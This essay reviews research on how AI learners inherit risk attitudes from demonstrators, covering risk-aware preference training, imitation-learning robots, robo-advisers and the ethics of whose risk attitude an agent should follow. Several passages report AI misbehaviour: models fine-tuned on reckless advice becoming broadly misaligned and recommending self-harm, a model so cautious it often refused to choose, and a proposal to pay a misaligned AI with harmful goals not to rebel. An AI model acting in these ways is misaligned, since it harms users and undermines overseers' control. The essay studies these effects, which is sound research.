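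In *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), "risk" refers to the possibility that training will move the model too far from its earlier behaviour, rather than to risk appetite. The method adds a penalty for this drift to DPO, using conditional value at risk or a similar measure at a level the developer sets. In tests on 170,000 conversations with an assistant, it nearly always predicted people's preferred answers more accurately than an earlier method while drifting less. A model trained this way could still recommend reckless investments if raters preferred such answers.

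Zhang and colleagues apply their risk measure at each step of an answer instead of once to the whole. Such nested measures can draw distinctions that raters' choices do not support. Suppose two plans each end with 0, 1, 2 or 3 points, all equally likely. In the first plan, the first of two coin tosses decides whether the total will be low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3). In the second plan, the first toss decides whether the total will be middling (1 or 2) or extreme (0 or 3). A rater who cares only about totals is indifferent between the plans. But if the learner averages the worst 75 per cent of cases at each toss, it values the first plan at 1 point and the second at 1.11. *RA-PbRL* (2024) gives a similar example, and its method also imposes a risk measure on the learner.

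A 2024 method by Chaudhary and colleagues trains a model to improve the worst fraction of its answers to each prompt, as scored by a reward model. That fraction is fixed during training. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) extend the method by training a single model that lets the user choose any fraction within a range. It performed about as well as models trained separately for each fraction, and feeding the fraction into the model's parameters worked more reliably than describing it in the prompt.

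This avoids inferring the user's risk attitude, but the setting applies to rewards that developers usually learn from comparisons. Suppose a driving assistant used the same approach with the rewards learned from the careless raters' data, and had to choose between a certain delay and a shortcut with a 5 per cent chance of a crash. If the user wants it to consider only the worst tenth of cases, it should choose the delay, because the true losses in those cases average −10 for the shortcut and −2 for the delay. But the learned losses average about −1.5 for the shortcut and −1.7 for the delay, so the assistant would take the shortcut.

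## What goes wrong when a learner copies the wrong risk attitude

People decide how much risk to take partly based on their abilities, so a cautious novice and a bold expert may both be acting sensibly. A learner that copies either one perfectly can still do badly if its own abilities are different.

### A cutoff that suited someone else

Suppose a clinic sees equal numbers of sick and healthy patients. Its doctors agree that failing to treat a sick patient does 7 units of harm and that treating a healthy one does 1. Each doctor forms an impression of how ill a patient looks. Psychologists measure how informative such impressions are with d′, the distance between the average impressions of sick and healthy patients, in standard deviations. A novice with a d′ of 1 often confuses the two groups, while an expert with a d′ of 3 rarely does.

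Given these harms, both doctors should treat anyone whose chance of being ill is above 1 in 8. If impressions follow a normal distribution, and zero on the scale is halfway between the two averages, the likelihood-ratio rule for radiologists gives

cutoff = −ln(7)/d′

The novice should treat everyone above −1.95, and the expert should treat everyone above −0.65. The novice's cutoff is lower because a novice's impression that someone is healthy is weaker evidence that they are.

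Suppose the clinic builds a program that matches one of these doctors at judging patients but uses the other's cutoff. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients, half of them sick.

| Judgement | Cutoff | Sick patients missed | Healthy patients treated | Average harm per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert's | 8 | 99 | 0.15 |
| Expert | Novice's | 0 | 336 | 0.34 |
| Novice | Novice's | 4 | 463 | 0.49 |
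| Novice | Expert's | 63 | 280 | 0.72 |

Copying the novice's cutoff more than doubles the harm done by a program with expert judgement. A program with a novice's judgement does even worse when it copies the expert's cutoff. It does more harm than treating every patient without looking at them, which would do 0.50 units of harm on average.

Nobody in this example has the wrong attitude to risk. The program should have copied the doctors' shared rule of treating when the chance of illness is above 1 in 8, and applied it to its own estimates. This works only if those estimates are accurate enough that about 1 in 8 of the patients the program places at the threshold are ill.

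Matching how often a doctor treats patients causes a similar problem. The novice treats 96 per cent of patients, and a program with expert judgement that treated the same share would do 0.46 units of harm. Hospitals may be tempted to set targets for treatment rates because the rates are easy to observe. In simulations based on their radiologist study, Chan and colleagues found that making all radiologists diagnose at the same rate could leave patients and hospitals worse off overall. An analyst who wrongly assumed that the radiologists were equally skilled would always recommend a uniform rate.

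### Boldness that depends on good execution

A driver doing 108 kilometres an hour with a one-second gap is 30 metres behind the car in front. If that car brakes hard and the driver brakes equally hard 0.8 seconds later, the driver stops with 6 metres to spare. A self-driving car that copies the gap but takes 1.2 seconds to respond would travel 36 metres before braking, and would crash.

Imitation makes this kind of mismatch likely, because a learner may copy what a demonstrator attempts without becoming equally good at it. The difference in skill may not show up under easy conditions. *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026) compares an expert with learners that imitated it in a robotic manipulation task. At normal speed, the best learner matched the expert, succeeding every time. At double speed, which the demonstrations had included, the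 expert succeeded in 84 of 100 trials and the learner in 53. Increasing the demonstrations from 50 to 297 raised success at normal speed from 27 to 100 per cent, but brought no corresponding improvement at double speed.

These success rates can reverse the decision about whether to hurry. Suppose an attempt takes 20 seconds at normal speed and 10 at double speed, and that after each failure someone has to clear up before the robot can try again. If clearing up takes R seconds and the robot fails a fraction f of its attempts, the average time per success at double speed is

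(10 + fR) / (1 − f)

Double speed saves the expert time if clearing up takes less than about 42 seconds, but it saves the learner time only if clearing up takes less than 1.3 seconds. If clearing up takes 30 seconds, the expert averages 18 seconds per success at double speed and the learner averages 45. An observer who tested both only at normal speed would see no sign of this difference.

Engineers sometimes want a robot to work faster than its demonstrator did. *SAIL* (2025) presents a system that varies the robot's speed during the task and corrects for changes in the controller's behavior at higher speeds. The system does not explicitly account for objects responding differently to faster contact, so a robot that follows its planned path well may still knock something over.

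The places where a demonstrator slows down can be more useful to a learner than the speed itself. People slow down when they guide something through a narrow gap, and Oh and Matsubara (2024), in *Leveraging Demonstrator-perceived Precision for Safe Interactive Imitation Learning of Clearance-limited Tasks*, use this to teach robots where precision matters. Their program estimates the average (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of the demonstrator's speed in each situation. It also trains several versions of the robot's controller and measures how much their proposed actions vary, which indicates how unsure the robot is. In one version of the method, the estimated risk is

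risk = variance of proposed actions / (μ + σ)

The robot hands control to a person when this figure passes a threshold. It can therefore continue in open space at a level of uncertainty that would be too high in a narrow gap. As it learns from the person's corrections, its uncertainty falls and it hands over control less often.

*Leveraging Human Risk Sensitivity for Enriching Imitation Learning* (Oh, 2024) reports that in a simulation of steering through two narrow gaps, 89 or 96 per cent of training attempts succeeded, depending on the version of its method, compared with 52 to 78 per cent for three earlier methods. The advantage was mainly in safety during training, since the fully trained robots did not perform significantly better on their own than those trained by one of the earlier methods.

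The demonstrator in this simulation was a program designed to slow down near walls, so its speed was an ideal guide to the danger. A person might instead slow down because of an unsteady hand, and a bold demonstrator might rush through a gap that the robot should approach carefully. Oh lists differences in demonstrators' sensitivity to risk as an open problem.

### Choosing demonstrators by their results

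A developer who wants competent demonstrators may pick those with the best results. When luck affects results, this favours people who take large risks. Suppose two groups of traders have no skill and gain nothing on average, but one group's portfolios have a yearly volatility of 10 per cent and the other's 30 per cent. If returns are normally distributed, 0.13 per cent of the cautious traders will gain more than 30 per cent in a year, compared with 16 per cent of the bold ones.

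If the groups are the same size, more than 99 per cent of the traders with such gains will be bold. Even if only one trader in ten is bold, bold traders will make up 93 per cent of these winners. A learner that copies the winners will take equally large risks and have a 16 per cent chance of losing more than 30 per cent the following year.

Modest skill does not overcome this effect. If the cautious traders had enough skill to gain 4 per cent a year on average, 0.47 per cent of them would gain more than 30 per cent in a given year. An unskilled bold trader would still be 34 times as likely to do so.

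Dividing each trader's gain by the volatility of their portfolio would remove the advantage of boldness, although not the effect of luck. But some risks rarely show up in a trader's record. Suppose a trader earns a steady income by insuring others against a market crash that happens in one year in 20. There is a 77 per cent chance of no crash in five years, in which case the trader will appear both skilled and cautious.

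Some machine-learning methods build in this kind of selection. In return-conditioned learning, engineers train a program to predict which action a demonstrator took, given the situation and the total reward that followed. They then ask the program for a high reward and have it take the action it predicts. By Bayes' rule, the probability of action a in situation s, given a reward of R, is

P(a | s, R) ∝ P(a | s) × P(R | s, a)

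The first term on the right is how often demonstrators took the action, and the second is how often the action led to that reward. The formula does not account for how bad the action's other results were.

Suppose half of the demonstrators took a guaranteed 1 point and the other half took a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of winning 10 points and a 90 per cent chance of losing 5. Everyone who earned 10 points had gambled. A program that learns from these demonstrations and is asked for 10 points will therefore gamble every time and lose 3.5 points on average.

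Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show that methods of this kind can fail dramatically when outcomes are random. Their solution, ESPER, groups records in a way that does not depend on chance events, then replaces each record's reward with its group's average. In the example, all the gamblers would be in one group with an average of −3.5, so a program asked for the highest available reward would take the certain point. They also tested ESPER on Connect Four and the puzzle game 2048, where it earned rewards much closer to those requested.

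In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues later developed another way to separate the effects of actions from those of luck. Their program learns a summary of what happened after each action and removes any information about chance events, leaving information about what the demonstrator could control.

These methods need both successful and unsuccessful records. If 5 per cent of attempts to overtake on a blind bend end in a crash, a developer who keeps only the fastest safe journeys removes every crash from the data, and the learner sees only drivers who overtook and arrived early.

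### How far a trained risk attitude spreads

Copying risky choices in one setting may also change how a learner behaves in others. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned some language models to always choose the risky option in a variety of invented scenarios, and others to always choose the safe one. The training data did not label the options as risky or safe, but the models could sometimes describe their own tendency afterwards, for example by calling themselves risky.

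Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, used the same design with Google's Gemma 3 to find out how this happens. Fine-tuning a single layer pushed the model's internal activity in nearly the same direction whatever text it was reading, including a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In models trained to play safe, that direction was associated with words such as "cautious" and "lowering" in several languages. Adding a constant push of this kind to the original model worked at least as well as fine-tuning. This may explain why an attitude learned from a narrow set of choices could spread, since the push isn't limited to the kinds of choices in the training data.

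A model that calls itself risky will not necessarily take more risks elsewhere. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models on two games from human psychology experiments. In one, the player turns over cards until they stop or hit a losing card. In the other, they pump up a balloon that may burst. The researchers found directions in each model's internal activity that separated its own bold and cautious choices. Pushing the model along these directions strongly changed how it played the same game, but only 7 per cent of the effect carried over to the other game, and the model's descriptions of itself hardly changed. Pushing it along directions based on descriptions of risk-taking people usually changed what it reported about itself, but never clearly changed how it played.

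These results may differ because of the training data. Betley and colleagues used many scenarios, which a general taste for risk explains better than any single rule about cards or balloons. Kocielnik and colleagues found each direction from a single game. If this explanation is right, varied demonstrations make a risk attitude more likely to spread, whether or not the developer wants it to.

Training on reckless advice can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow fault starts to misbehave on unrelated questions, such as by recommending self-harm. Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) created datasets of risky financial advice, advice promoting extreme sports and bad medical advice, which researchers use to study this effect. A similar financial dataset in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) includes suggestions to put emergency savings into volatile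 assets and to borrow money to speculate.

The effect does not always appear. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers trained two models on each of Turner and colleagues' three datasets, with ordinary conversations making up half of the training data. Only one of the six models, Qwen3-8B trained on financial advice, became significantly misaligned, giving misaligned answers 18 per cent of the time, plus or minus 8 points. The researchers credit the ordinary conversations with suppressing the effect in the others.

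An appetite for risk is also a doubtful explanation for the wider misbehaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including personal finance, law, maths and car maintenance. All eight sets caused similar levels of misalignment, and subtle errors caused slightly more than obvious ones. Wrong maths answers do not teach an appetite for risk, so the model more likely learns to be an assistant that gives people bad advice, of which reckless investment tips are one example.

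A more recent experiment put the bad advice in the prompt instead of the training data. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) gave models eight examples of risky financial or extreme-sports advice and then asked them unrelated questions. Both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 were susceptible, but the effect depended on whether the prompt presented the examples as a text to continue. To check that the misbehaviour had really spread, the researchers also scored the models on a stricter set of 35 questions, which excluded any of the original 64 that were close to finance, physical danger, medical safety or crime.

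Learned caution can also spread to other tasks. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. A 10 per cent rise in a model's ethics score went with a fall of 2 to 8 per cent in its appetite for risk. The added caution also affected the models' economic forecasts, which should not depend on how much risk the forecaster likes. A user who allowed for risk when acting on such a forecast would count the same caution twice.

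More recent models do not all follow this pattern. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.6 tokens, while GPT-5.6 valued it at about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral on their scale. Many of the newest models were risk-neutral in every setting, and legal or moral constraints in the scenarios had surprisingly little effect on the choices of some, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and more sensitive to the setting, and Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose. A uniform attitude makes a model easier to predict, but maximising the average payoff may suit small bets much better than decisions that could ruin someone.

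### When copying caution is a sensible safeguard

Developers often do not know how competent a new learner is, and copying a cautious demonstrator may then be the best available policy. Suppose the clinic does not know whether its program judges patients like the novice or like the expert. Using the novice's cutoff does less harm on average if there is more than a 44 per cent chance that the program is only as good as the novice. If a missed illness did 50 units of harm instead of 7, and both doctors had adjusted their cutoffs accordingly, that threshold would fall to 22 per cent, so the clinic should sometimes copy the novice even when the program is probably as good as the expert.

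This argument depends on the cautious action also being safer for the learner. A nervous driver who joins a motorway slowly may feel careful but creates a danger, and a learner that copied this would gain nothing.

Where caution does help, developers can design it to fade as evidence of competence accumulates, as Oh and Matsubara did with their robot. Liu and colleagues' method sets a language model's caution at the time of use, so developers could also start with a cautious setting and relax it after tests, without retraining the model.

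Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, gives a different reason to make AI systems cautious. It argues for training them to be averse to risk with resources such as money, so that people might be able to pay a system that turned out to have harmful goals to cooperate. A risk-averse system would prefer a likely modest payment to a small chance of seizing much more.

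The utility function they recommend shows why this could be affordable. Under constant absolute risk aversion,

u(x) = −exp(−αx)

where x is the system's wealth and α sets its caution. With α at 0.01 per dollar, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38 for certain. Utility can never rise above zero, so even unlimited wealth has a limited appeal. Suppose a system that owns nothing could rebel, with a probability p of gaining unlimited wealth and otherwise ending up with nothing. It would be equally happy with a certain payment of −100 ln(1 − p) dollars. That is $69 if the rebellion has an even chance of success and $230 if the chance is 90 per cent. A risk-neutral system would reject any payment that people could afford.

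This safeguard works only if the trained caution carries over to stakes far larger than any in training. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B to make cautious choices in low-stakes gambles and then tested it on astronomically large ones. It chose the safe, cooperative option 2 per cent of the time before training, about 70 per cent after training on worked examples, 52 per cent after direct preference optimization and 39 per cent when its internal activations were adjusted directly. Despite these large gains, a system that fails to choose the safe option in three cases out of ten is not safe, and the researchers do not consider the method reliable yet.

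A model that has learned caution from examples can also stop being cautious when the format of the question changes. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared training on examples with character training, which teaches a model to behave as though it had read a description of itself as risk-averse. When they replaced the list of options with an open question about how much to invest, models trained on examples often repeated their usual form of answer and put the entire budget into the gamble. Across four kinds of changed test, the best character-trained versions of two Qwen models made the intended choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for versions trained on examples. For two Gemma models, training on examples worked as well or better.

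Character training had its own drawbacks. It made the larger Gemma model too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion, and it unintentionally strengthened all four models' preference for immediate rewards. Even when developers deliberately add caution as a safeguard, they therefore need to check how cautious the model has become and what else has changed.

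Caution can also keep a developer from learning that it is no longer necessary. A car that always stays three seconds behind the one in front provides no evidence of whether two seconds would be safe. Its engineers would have to measure its reactions and braking separately, for example on a closed track, before letting it follow more closely on the road.

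## Whose risk attitude the learner should have

Suppose a developer has accurately measured a user's risk attitude, separately from the effects of poor judgement, decision noise and clumsy execution. The developer still has to decide whether an assistant acting for that user should adopt it. Human professionals vary in how far they follow their clients. A personal assistant usually does what the client would do, but a doctor doesn't have to order every test that an anxious patient wants.

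### Matching the user

Clatterbuck and colleagues wrote three papers for the research organisation Rethink Priorities on whose attitude to risk an AI system should have. They distinguish proxy agents, which represent their users and should take the risks their users would take, from off-the-shelf tools, which only have to produce good results. The developer of a tool can give it one attitude to risk or offer a few versions with different attitudes. An assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in someone's name is more like a proxy, and would misrepresent a cautious user if it took bold risks.

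The case for matching a user's risk attitude depends partly on why that attitude matters to the user. Suppose a financial adviser stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on a reckless bet and makes a small profit. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that if the client's caution is only a strategy for getting money, the client has lost nothing of value. If the client also cares about not being exposed to such risks, the client has lost something even though the bet paid off. An assistant therefore has more room to depart from the user's risk attitude when that attitude is only a strategy. But even a client who cares only about money could object that the odds were bad when the adviser placed the bet.

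Matching is also harder when one person's attitudes conflict. For example, someone may pick the safest option for every investment and be equally anxious to avoid retiring with too little money. Those safe choices may lead to that outcome, so an adviser cannot defer to both kinds of caution.

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, gives a political argument for matching. Reasonable people disagree about how much risk to take, so companies and governments arguably should not impose one answer on everyone. Engineers usually do impose one, because they design artificial agents to maximise the average of some score. Suppose a rescue team can either save one person for certain or go to another accident, where it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Maximising the average number of lives saved requires the gamble, even if the chance of success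 were only 34 per cent. Many thoughtful people would save the one person, and Thoma considers that choice neither irrational nor immoral.

### A cautious default

Developers often do not know a user's attitude to risk. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that someone choosing for a stranger should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, unless they know the stranger's own attitude, in which case they should follow that.

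In Buchak's example, an acquaintance has shoulder pain that could come from a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave a spasm moderately painful and a pulled muscle mildly painful. If the two causes are equally likely, Buchak thinks you should apply ice, even if you would risk using heat on your own shoulder.

The rule does not always favour the safest option. In Buchak's theory of choice, a person starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r(p) of its probability p. Setting r(p) = p gives ordinary expected utility, while a cautious person might use r(p) = p². Suppose relief is worth 10, mild pain 6, moderate pain 4 and intense pain 0. If the chance of a spasm is p, then

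value of heat = 10r(p)

value of ice = 4 + 2r(1 − p)

Heat is better when a spasm is more than 50 per cent likely if r(p) = p, and when it is more than 65 per cent likely if r(p) = p². If r(p) = p² is the most cautious reasonable attitude, you should switch to heat at 65 per cent, although some risk of intense pain remains.

Buchak contrasts taking a risk on someone's behalf with buying them ice cream. If you do not know which flavour they like, it helps to learn that most people prefer chocolate. But the fact that most people would accept a risk is not enough to justify imposing it on someone who may belong to a sizeable minority who would refuse.

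Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the rule counts the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of denying them gains. A bold investor with a cautious assistant can reasonably complain of losing the chance of a much larger pension. Treating that as less serious than losing existing savings already reflects a cautious attitude to risk. The objection is strong where money is at stake, but weaker for severe injuries, which later gains may not make up for.

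Buchak also uses the rule to argue that society should give extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off. Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, replies that this argument leads to choices that every rational individual involved would reject. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, disputes the argument's assumption that people should reason as if they were equally likely to be anyone. Neither objection directly undermines the advice about the shoulder. Nebel's objection is more worrying for a developer who sets one default for millions of users, because that is closer to a choice for a whole society.

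### A gamble to refuse once and accept a thousand times

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a coin toss that wins $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails. Many people would refuse it, although it gains $125 on average. The table shows the results of taking the bet repeatedly when each toss is independent.

| Number of bets | Average total | Chance of an overall loss | Average total in the worst tenth of cases |
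|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $125 | 50% | −$750 |
| 100 | $12,500 | 7% | −$2,900 |
| 1,000 | $125,000 | 3 in a million | $76,000 |

A person who judges bets by the worst tenth of outcomes may refuse to take a favorable bet once, or even a hundred times, but agree to take it a thousand times. An assistant that makes many small decisions for such a person should therefore take more risk in each one than the person would take in a single decision.

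Expected utility can give a different answer. The economist Paul Samuelson showed in 1963 that someone who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth they might reach during the series must also refuse the series. Thornley and MacAskill recommend a utility function with constant absolute risk aversion for AI systems. With α at 0.0005 per dollar, a person with this function would pay about $61 to avoid one bet and about $61,000 to avoid a thousand, even though the thousand bets together have only a tiny chance of losing money. A learner that inferred this function from one refusal would turn down the series, which the demonstrator might accept. Asking the demonstrator about the series as well would reveal the error.

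The person must also have enough money to absorb early losses. Someone with only $6,000 has around a 15 per cent chance of being unable to cover the next loss at some point in the series. The bets must be largely independent too. If every pair had a correlation of just 0.1, perhaps because they all depended partly on the economy, the chance of an overall loss after a thousand bets would rise to about a third.

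### Many users, one design

A designer may control thousands of decisions that users would each have faced once. Thoma argues that an artificial agent's attitude to risk should therefore depend on whom it acts for. An agent acting for an individual user should sometimes be cautious, but one acting for designers or regulators, who can see the combined results, should maximise their average.

Over 100 independent rescues, always choosing to save one person for certain saves 100 people, while always taking a gamble that is equally likely to save three people or none saves 150 on average. The chance that the gamble saves fewer than 100 is below one in 2,000. If its chance of success is 34 per cent, the gamble saves only 102 on average, and it would take about 20,000 rescues to be 98 per cent sure that gambling saves more people.

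Thoma's other example is a self-driving car approaching a person stumbling beside the road. Staying in lane has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing that person, and changing lanes has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing two people in another car. Some drivers would stay in lane to avoid any chance of killing two. But if cars met this situation 100,000 times, staying would kill 300 people on average and changing would kill 200.

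These results assume that the cars know the odds and that each outcome is independent. If all the cars ran the same software and it underestimated the danger of changing lanes by half, changing lanes would kill 400 people on average. An error shared by every car does not average out over more decisions, so a developer needs good evidence of the learner's competence before making it risk-neutral on these grounds.

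The argument also depends on who bears the losses. If 1,000 users each take the coin bet once, together they gain $125,000 on average, but about 500 of them lose $750 each and get no benefit from the others' winnings. In the rescue example, someone who did not know which accident they would be in would have a better chance of survival under the bolder policy. The argument from large numbers is therefore more convincing for rescue services than for personal finance.

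Thoma accepts that cautious agents will almost certainly produce worse results overall, while risk-neutral agents will make decisions that many users would reject and may still feel responsible for. Either choice also makes responsibility harder to share, because it seems unfair to blame designers for the extra deaths that result from respecting users' caution, or to blame users for a gamble that makes sense only as part of a policy.

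### Third parties and liability

A user's risk attitude counts for less when other people bear the risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine someone so averse to being late that their self-driving car exceeds the speed limit by 30 miles an hour. Acting on the user's caution about lateness endangers everyone.

One solution is for agents to match a user's risk attitude only within limits. Developers could also start from a default that users can partly adjust, offer a menu of fixed attitudes, or make an agent more cautious with large investments than with restaurant bookings. Clatterbuck and colleagues, whose work received funding from OpenAI, argue that such limits protect developers as well as the public. A developer is reckless if they release an agent they know takes unreasonable risks, and negligent if they never test how it handles risk.

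The law on such agents is unsettled. When Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a refund that company policy did not allow, a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay. An agent that matched its user very closely might shift more legal liability to the user, although Clatterbuck and colleagues think the developer would remain morally responsible for supplying it.

Liability can also encourage bad design. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact, and prosecutors charged only the human supervisor. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that developers may be tempted to have AI agents ask for the user's approval at the last second, which could shift the blame to the user without giving them real control.

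Agents can also affect other people without breaking any rules. If many traders used bold agents, the agents might drive up prices until cautious people had to either take more risk or leave the market. Drivers face similar pressure when everyone around them is speeding.

### Conflicting evidence about a user's attitude

Matching someone's risk attitude requires good evidence. The main kinds are observed behaviour, people's descriptions of themselves and choices between hypothetical gambles, and they often conflict. Clatterbuck and colleagues trust the hypothetical choices least. A 2014 review by Holt and Laury found that the experimental method affected both how cautious people appeared and how they ranked against one another in caution.

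Observed behaviour has real consequences, and a trading app's records cover the same kinds of decisions that an investment assistant would make. But the records may not show which alternatives the user considered, and they include the user's mistakes. A hypothetical gamble with stated odds at least removes errors in judging the odds, so it can be better evidence of how much risk the user wants, even when the records better predict what the user will do.

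Broad questions work better than questions about particular decisions, which people remember poorly and may describe in a flattering way. Dohmen and colleagues asked about 22,000 Germans how willing they were to take risks, and the answers predicted choices in experiments with real money. People's answers about areas such as driving, health and careers correlated with each other at around 0.5, and a single common factor explained about 60 per cent of the variation. So the same person may still be relaxed about catching flights but cautious about a pension.

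Clatterbuck and colleagues favour ready-made risk classes. They would sort users into five groups by their answer on a scale from 0 to 10, then adjust within each area of life. In their illustration, an assistant would get the most cautious users to the airport six hours before an international flight, average users three hours before and the boldest one hour before. The assistant could then learn from when each user actually arrives. This adjustment brings back the problem of separating risk appetite from competence, because a frequent flyer who knows the airport well may arrive close to departure without being bold.

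In the experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, by contrast, people's past lottery choices conveyed their preferences to an AI agent better, on average, than their written instructions did. But the agent was tested on further lotteries, which gives past lottery choices an advantage, so the result does not show that these choices would predict how someone wants their savings managed.

An agent can also ask for feedback that distinguishes bad luck from unwanted risk. After a missed connection, for example, it could tell the user that the chance of missing it was 20 per cent and ask whether to make similar decisions in future. Clatterbuck and colleagues expect this to reveal more than asking the user to rate the result. However, someone stranded at an airport may give a more cautious answer than they would a week later.

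### Copying a risk profile or setting one

Once developers have decided how closely a learner should follow a demonstrator, they need a method for training it to do so. Generative adversarial imitation learning trains two programs together. One imitates the demonstrator, and the other learns to distinguish the imitator's behavior from the demonstrator's. Training continues until the second program can no longer do this reliably.

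Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, show that a learner can closely match a demonstrator's typical behaviour and still have much worse bad outcomes. Their aim is to

minimise E[C] subject to CVaR(C) ≤ CVaR(C_demonstrator)

where C is the total cost of an attempt and CVaR is conditional value at risk. They tested the method on a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, with random disturbances. Here a higher score is better.

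| | Average score | Average score in the worst 30% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 333 | 294 |
| Ordinary adversarial imitation | 296 | 109 |
| Risk-sensitive version | 319 | 208 |

The new method greatly reduced the gap in the worst cases but did not close it. Across the four tasks Lacotte and colleagues tried, its advantage on measures of risk was statistically significant only when they counted the ten best of the last 100 versions of each program.

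As written, the formula sets a limit on bad outcomes. A learner with better reflexes could take risks that the demonstrator avoided, as long as its worst results were no worse than the demonstrator's. But the learner does not know the true costs, so in practice the method matches the demonstrator's whole risk profile, including any caution that suited only the demonstrator's abilities. Lacotte and colleagues leave it to future work to build a learner that can be deliberately bolder or more cautious than its demonstrator.

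Daniel Brown, Scott Niekum and Marek Petrik (2020) let the developer set the caution in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. Their method uses demonstrations to estimate how likely each possible reward function is. It then chooses the plan with the highest value of

λ × average reward + (1 − λ) × CVaR of reward

Both the average and the CVaR are taken over the possible reward functions. The developer chooses the fraction of worst cases to consider and λ, which here measures risk tolerance instead of decision noise.

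For example, suppose a delivery robot has never seen a demonstrator cross a lawn. It estimates a 90 per cent chance that crossing is harmless and it gains 2 points, and a 10 per cent chance that the owner minds and it loses 10. Keeping to the path scores zero. Crossing gains 0.8 points on average but loses 10 in the worst tenth of cases, so the robot crosses only if λ is above about 0.93.

This caution applies to uncertainty about what the demonstrator wants, not to chance events. If it were already known that the owner minded only broken flowers, and crossing had a 10 per cent chance of breaking some, the method would average over that chance. A developer who wanted caution about accidents would have to add it separately. A developer who sets λ by hand still needs to separate risk attitude from goals. If the demonstrator's caution has been mistaken for a strong dislike of accidents, a cautious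 setting will count that caution twice.

### Robo-advisers

Robo-advisers, online services that choose and manage investments automatically, already have to turn clients' attitudes to risk into investment decisions. Most give new clients a short questionnaire and use the answers to assign one of several portfolios. European Union rules require investment advisers to find out how much risk clients will tolerate and how large a loss they can bear. The two can differ widely, since a bold client with few savings may accept risks they cannot afford.

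Clatterbuck and colleagues see investment menus, such as one from the US broker Charles Schwab, as a model for other AI agents. Schwab's conservative portfolio, with 30 per cent in shares, would have returned 8.1 per cent a year between 1970 and 2014, with a maximum loss of 14 per cent. The aggressive portfolio, with 80 per cent in shares, would have returned 10 per cent, with a maximum loss of 44 per cent. Clients can compare these results instead of choosing between abstract gambles, and the broker excludes extremes such as holding only shares. A travel assistant could similarly show how often users of each version miss flights and how long they wait at airports.

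Some researchers have designed robo-advisers that learn from clients' decisions. In a model by Humoud Alsabah, Agostino Capponi and colleagues (2021), the adviser occasionally asks the client to choose a portfolio and uses the choices to estimate risk aversion. It can do better than the client would alone because it corrects for the client's mistakes, but this relies on a model of which choices are mistakes. Capponi and two other colleagues later studied how often an adviser should consult its clients. Frequent contact keeps the estimate up to date but also lets temporary reactions affect it, such as a wish to sell after a market fall.

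More recent systems use language models, which can take a risk attitude from a written instruction. *AlphaAgents* (2025) describes a team of such models that picks shares. One agent recommended selling a company's shares when told to be risk-averse and buying them when told to be risk-neutral. Telling it to seek risk produced almost the same output as telling it to be neutral, so the researchers dropped the risk-seeking setting from their final evaluation.

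*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) reports that models asked to act as a particular user may follow the description inconsistently, especially when the preferences are uncommon, or fall back on stereotypes. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) finds that, in simulated drone navigation, medical triage and investment tasks, some models also have stable risk attitudes of their own. A robo-adviser built on such a model could record a client's answers correctly and still invest according to the model's attitude, so its developer would need to test the portfolios it produces as well as the questionnaire.
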